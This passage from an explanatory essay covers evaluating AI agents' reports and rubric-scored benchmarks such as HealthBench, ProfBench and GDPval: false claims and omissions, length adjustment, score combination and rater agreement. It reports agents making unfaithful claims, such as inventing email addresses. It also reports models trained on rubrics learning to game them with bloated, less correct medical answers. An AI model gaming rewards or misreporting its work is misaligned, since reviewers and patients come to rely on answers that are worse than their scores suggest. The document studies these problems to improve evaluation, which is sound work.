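An evaluator needs to count both false claims and omissions. An agent that writes only "Done" makes one claim, so it has little room for falsehood, but it leaves out everything that matters. An agent that pastes in its entire log omits nothing, but nobody can use the result. An evaluator can detect this second problem by timing how long readers take to reach the right decision, which in this example is to hold back the reminders.

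Comparisons between agents also need to allow for length. Suppose that each claim has the same chance $q$ of being false or unsupported, independently of the others. A report with $n$ claims then contains at least one bad claim with probability

$$P=1-(1-q)^n.$$

If the reports in SWE-chat made ten claims each, the 37% figure would correspond to a $q$ of about 4.6%. An agent with the same $q$ that made 20 claims per report would make at least one bad claim in about 61% of its reports. Dividing the number of bad claims by the total number of claims removes this penalty for longer reports, but then an agent can improve its score by adding trivial truths such as "I opened the file". Publishing the number of claims, the number of bad ones and the number of omissions is safest.

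Checking every claim by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to list a report's claims and compare them with the log. They instructed it to look for the kinds of error found in the withdrawn claims. On 419 of the reports, it had an average F1 score of 0.93 across faithful and unfaithful verdicts. The same model scored about 0.80 when the researchers only asked it whether the report contained unfaithful claims. One researcher made the human marks and a second verified them, so they may also contain errors. FaithDetector doesn't look for omissions, so it would probably have missed much of what was wrong with the write-ups in Epoch AI's experiment.

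### Too much to review

Reports also matter because people have less and less time to check the work itself. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per person had nearly doubled by the end.

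The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled too. Within months of the chief's instruction, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were, and a growing share of the human reviews were approvals without a comment. A reviewer who used to spend 15 minutes on each change now has seven and a half if their working hours stay the same, so a report that points to the riskiest part would help more than before.

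But He and colleagues also found that the company didn't undo or repair merged changes any more often than before. This is some evidence that lighter review did little harm, although these measures only capture faults that somebody noticed and acted on during the study. The study also covers only one company, and an unusually keen one.

Some programmers go further and want to remove human review altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between people who see review as the bottleneck on gains from AI and people who want a human to remain accountable at every step. The company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code. If automatic checks became good enough, the argument goes, nobody would need the agent's report either.

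Better checks would make some of a report unnecessary. A program can count the library's records more reliably than an agent can describe them. Software can also record which tests ran on which version, so readers don't have to take the agent's word for it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) lists several tools of this kind, including one that, as the agent writes, links each claim to the tool output that supports it.

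But an automatic check only covers what somebody thought to check. Nobody at the library would have written a test for made-up email addresses, because nobody expected the agent to make any up. Stricter tests may also reject good solutions. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real pull requests can do this, because they were written to confirm one particular change. In a report, the agent can tell the user about choices it made that the instructions didn't cover.

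Agents' reports also need to be accurate when the reviewer is an AI. Yang and colleagues point to evidence that AI judges can take confident closing language as a sign of success. If a company replaces its human reviewers with such a judge, an agent's claim that the code is "production-ready" may get a faulty change approved without any person reading the claim or the code.

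## How can one evaluation combine marks for content and communication?

An evaluator who tests an agent's work and checks its report gives two marks, but a company choosing between agents usually wants one ranking. A few benchmarks already combine such marks. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 to test medical advice, does so by adding up points.

### Adding up points for medical advice

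HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations that end with a message from a patient or a health worker, and the model under test writes the next reply. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a competing Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the replies, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with positive points for what a good reply contains and negative points for errors or harmful advice. GPT-4.1 checks the reply against each criterion separately.

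Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give the scoring rule. If criterion $i$ is worth $p_i$ points, and $m_i$ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_{p_i>0}p_i},$$

and a negative result counts as zero. Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following.

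Suppose that a man who takes lisinopril for his blood pressure asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. One model writes a long reply that contains everything he needs, but the warning comes in the ninth paragraph, as "NSAIDs may attenuate the antihypertensive effect and impair renal function". Another model writes two sentences. They tell him that ibuprofen can raise his blood pressure and harm his kidneys, and that paracetamol is usually the better choice. An invented rubric might score the replies like this:

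| Criterion | Axis | Points | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about blood pressure and kidneys | Accuracy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Suggests paracetamol | Completeness | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Asks about kidney disease | Context awareness | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Lists symptoms that need a doctor | Completeness | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Puts the warning first, in plain words | Communication quality | 3 | 0 | 3 |
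| Total | | 30 | 27 | 20 |

The long reply scores 27/30, or 0.90, and the short one scores 0.67. A patient who stops reading the long reply after two paragraphs will miss the warning and take the ibuprofen, but the model loses only a tenth of the marks for putting the warning so late.

Physicians can make communication count for much more. In one HealthBench conversation that Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce, a clinician has a patient with haemophilia who keeps bleeding and losing blood pressure. A reply earns 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs the clinician to emergency help. The example reply met only the fluids criterion, so it got 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, which counts as zero. It would have scored 7/25 (0.28) if it had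 also told the clinician to call for help in the tenth paragraph, and 17/25 (0.68) if it had done so in the first sentence.

A model's average on the communication axis measures only part of how well it communicates. Ravichandran and colleagues put signalling uncertainty under accuracy, and responding to the user's role under context awareness. In one of their examples, the requirement that an emergency referral appear "early and clearly" counts towards completeness. None of the five axis definitions includes crediting sources. To find out why a model scored badly, an evaluator should therefore read the criteria it failed, which are specific enough to be useful, rather than rely on the axis averages.

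OpenAI checked its judge, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 grades from physicians and found a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 from a second run. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge that guessed at random would get at most about 0.5. But the physicians' grades cover only 34 general criteria that many conversations share, so the check gives no direct evidence about the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

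### Correcting for length

When a score is a sum of points, every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) acknowledges this and reports HealthBench scores with an adjustment, which OpenAI estimated by running several models at different verbosity settings. For replies with an average length of $L$ characters, the adjusted score out of 100 is

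$$\text{adjusted}=\text{raw}-2.99\times\frac{L-2000}{500}.$$

GPT-5.1 Instant had a raw score of 50.8 with replies averaging 2,208 characters, while GPT-5.3 Instant had 47.9 with replies averaging 1,724. After the adjustment for length, both score 49.6. Like style control, the adjustment deducts as much for useful detail as for padding. It also can't be right for very short replies, since an empty one would gain 12 points.

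Adjusting for length makes old and new scores hard to compare. OpenAI earlier reported unadjusted HealthBench scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o and 59.8 for o3, and it has since changed its implementation of the test. In 2026 it released *HealthBench Professional*, which tests models on clinicians' work in care consultation, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each conversation. The AI software company Vellum lists length-adjusted scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra at its launch in September, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's lead is uncertain because OpenAI corrected the model's HealthBench results later that month after finding a misconfiguration, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

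### Professional reports and finished deliverables

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted criteria to grade long reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. One task is to write an investment memo on how an international vaccination programme raised money on capital markets. Thirty-eight professionals wrote 80 tasks, each with about 15 to 60 criteria, and spent 10 to 20 hours on each task. They weighted each criterion from 1 ("additional") to 4 ("critical"), and a report's score is the weighted share of the criteria that it meets.

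Only 3.0% of ProfBench's criteria concern style, compared with 62.9% for reasoning and 34.1% for extracting information. If the style criteria have average weights, a report can fail all of them and still score 97%. The style score also varies a lot from run to run because so few criteria contribute to it. Over 16 runs, GPT-5's overall score of 65.9% had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, while its style score of 65.3% had a standard deviation of 7.7 points. A low ProfBench score can show exactly which fact or inference is missing, but it shows little about whether a client could find the main conclusion.

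*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables from models and a human professional, rather than scoring them against criteria. The experts considered structure, style and format as well as correctness, so a wrong total and an unreadable slide could both affect the same ranking. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons.

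A verdict like this reflects faults that nobody listed in a rubric, but it doesn't identify them. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore sorted the experts' written reasons by type. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions. Each deliverable got at most one label, so a deliverable with both a wrong total and an unreadable slide would be counted under only one of those faults.

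Black squares had spoiled over half of GPT-5's PDF files. After researchers told the model to inspect its pages as images before submitting them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The new instructions also included checking its work for errors, so better formatting may account for only part of the gain.

The main drawback of GDPval's method is the time it takes. A comparison took over an hour on average, and each model needed nine comparisons per task, or about 2,000 hours in total. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that a cheap Gemini model agreed with experts in 23 of 32 comparisons. This is encouraging, but 32 comparisons are far too few to show that the model can replace experts.

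### Three systems and four rankings

The ranking of systems can depend on how an evaluation combines their marks for content and communication. Suppose three systems answer the same 100 questions, and graders mark each answer right or wrong and give its communication a mark out of 100.

| | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 85 | 70 | 40 |
| Average communication mark, right answers | 70 | 80 | 90 |
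| Average communication mark, wrong answers | 30 | 90 | 60 |

Let $c$ be the share of right answers, and let $u$ and $v$ be the average communication marks on right and wrong answers. If correctness has weight $w$, the weighted sum is

$$100wc+(1-w)\left[cu+(1-c)v\right].$$

A gate that gives communication no credit when the answer is wrong leaves $cu$. Scoring communication only on right answers leaves $u$. With equal weights in the sum, the results are:

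| Method | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for correctness and communication | 85 and 64 | 70 and 83 | 40 and 72 | Ash and Birch, one each |
| Weighted sum | 74.5 | 76.5 | 56 | Birch |
| Gate on correctness | 59.5 | 56 | 36 | Ash |
| Communication on right answers only | 70 | 80 | 90 | Cedar |

Separate scores, like First Proof's three marks, rule out Cedar, which is behind Birch on both content and communication, but they don't produce a winner. Someone who needs correct answers and can edit the prose would choose Ash, while someone who can check answers but has little time to read would perhaps choose Birch.

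Birch wins the weighted sum partly because its well-written wrong answers contribute 13.5 of its 76.5 points. The result also depends on the chosen weight, and Ash would lead if correctness counted for more than about 56%.

The gate removes the credit for well-written wrong answers. *ClinConsensus* applies a gate to each reply, giving it no marks unless it meets at least 10 of its 30 criteria, and the blockers in FrontierCode work similarly. But a gate gives a wrong answer zero whether the system bluffs or warns the reader that the answer may be wrong. Evaluators who use a gate should therefore also publish the communication marks on wrong answers. Birch's 90 would be a good sign if it came from candid warnings, but polish on wrong answers would be a bad sign.

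Cedar's first place in the last row is misleading because the systems are no longer answering the same questions. Suppose that Cedar's 40 right answers were all to easy questions, which are also easy to explain. Ash might average 92.5 on those same 40 and 50 on the 45 harder questions that it also got right. Its overall average is then

$$\frac{40\times 92.5+45\times 50}{85}=70.$$

Ash explains the easy questions better than Cedar but ends up 20 points behind because its score also includes the hard questions it solved. Comparing the systems only on questions they all solved would correct this but leave out the hard questions, where a clear explanation may matter most. An evaluator can include the hard questions by giving every system the same finished solutions to explain, as in the design with a separate solver and translator. This tests how well a system explains a solution, but not how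 candidly it reports its own work.

### When raters disagree

All these methods assume that the marks mean the same thing whoever gives them. Raters can agree often just by luck, especially if they give most answers the same mark. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

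Suppose two raters mark 100 answers. They agree that 45 are right and 45 are wrong, and they disagree on the other 10, with each rater calling 5 of those right. Their agreement is 90%. Each rater calls half the answers right, so the expected agreement by chance is 50%, and $\kappa=(0.90-0.50)/(1-0.50)=0.80$.

For exposition, the raters both call 70 answers clear and 10 unclear, and the 20 disagreements again split evenly. Agreement is still 80%, but each rater calls 80 answers clear, so they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% by chance, and $\kappa=0.12/0.32\approx 0.38$.

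Averaging the marks of several raters helps. When raters use "clear" equally often, as these two do, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing gives the reliability of an average over $k$ of them:

$$r_k=\frac{k\kappa}{1+(k-1)\kappa}.$$

For exposition, it takes seven raters to reach the 0.80 that a single rater achieves for correctness.

Narrower criteria are usually cheaper than seven raters. In the library database example, raters could disagree about whether the agent's report is clear, but they would hardly disagree about whether it tells the librarian to replace the made-up email addresses before sending reminders. Most of ProfBench's criteria are this specific, and its raters reached 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. GDPval's experts judged whole deliverables and agreed 71% of the time, which is a kappa of only 0.42 if chance agreement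 was 50%. The tasks also differ, so narrower criteria may not explain the whole gap.

Adding raters doesn't help if they have different readers in mind, because the average of a pharmacist's mark and a patient's wouldn't show how well the answer serves either of them. HealthBench partly avoids this problem because physicians wrote most of its criteria for specific conversations, in which the user is often recognisably a patient or a clinician. A benchmark meant for both audiences should have separate criteria and scores for each.

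### What happens when models train on the rubric?

Developers also use rubrics as rewards in training, which can teach a model to meet the criteria without writing better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics and had three leading models compare its answers with those from before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

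A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including specific content. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that they carried 76.1% in HealthBench. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be bloated or subtly false. The study didn't test this explanation by changing the balance of criteria.

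The quality of the judge matters too. With a weaker judge in training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. In many of these mistakes, the judge credited a criterion with two requirements when only one was met.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal and attributes part of it to adding up points. After training on a weighted sum, a small model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in verbose text. Cutting the answers by 42% did not change the consensus score, so length was not the whole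 problem.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording the change in reward. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give points only when a reply meets every criterion in the group. In the ibuprofen example, the warning and its placement could form one group worth 13 points, paracetamol another worth 7, and the question and the list of symptoms a third worth 10. The long reply then loses all 13 points for burying the warning and scores 17/30, or 0.57. The short reply still scores 0.67, so it now ranks higher, although no criterion has changed. In the experiment, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered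 about a third of the lost score. A fuller version, which also cancels a group's points for faults such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. AI judges, not physicians, gave all these marks.

Other remedies change the training. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice, as *RubricArmor* (2026) explains. To detect gaming, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge grade the same answers and counts the criteria that only the training judge marks as met. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some parts of the rubric score fall systematically while the total rises. An outside evaluator seldom knows which rubrics a developer has trained on, so it makes sense to publish the score for each part as well as the total, and to keep some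 criteria private.

### A procedure for a small budget

Running a rubric benchmark is cheap compared with writing one. By the estimate of Wang and colleagues, grading one set of ProfBench reports with their chosen judge costs $0.70, and a full round with o3 writing 16 reports per task costs $48, compared with up to $300 for HealthBench. Most of an evaluator's budget will go on people's time. About 55 hours is enough to compare three systems on 40 tasks:

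1. Choose one kind of reader and write down what that person has to decide after reading an answer. Pick 40 tasks whose answers an expert can check in about ten minutes.
2. For each task, write five or six yes-or-no criteria for communication, with one requirement in each. Include at least two faults to avoid, such as claiming a check that the system did not make. This takes about ten hours.
3. Have one expert mark all 120 answers for correctness, which takes 20 hours. Have other people mark communication, to limit the halo effect, and ask everyone to label faults that count on both sides.
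4. Have two raters mark communication on the same 30 answers and work out kappa for each criterion. Rewrite any criterion below about 0.6, or add raters for it, and then have both raters mark everything. At five minutes per answer, this takes another 20 hours.
5. Use an AI judge to save time only on criteria where it agrees with the raters about as well as they agree with each other. Choose one from a developer whose systems are not in the test.
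6. Show somebody who hasn't seen the rubric the unlabelled answers to 15 of the tasks, and ask which answer they would rather receive and why. This takes about five hours. If their choices often contradict the scores, look in their reasons for a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.
7. Report the share of right answers, the communication marks on right and on wrong answers, the marks on tasks that every system solved, and the average length. If someone needs a single ranking, use the gate and publish the other figures next to it.

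With 40 tasks, a system that gets 70% right has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the test can distinguish Ash from Cedar but can't reliably distinguish Ash from Birch. Extra money should go first to more tasks. Repeated runs help most on tasks where a system's score varies a lot. Wang and colleagues concentrated their runs on those tasks and needed three quarters fewer runs, without making their estimates less reliable.
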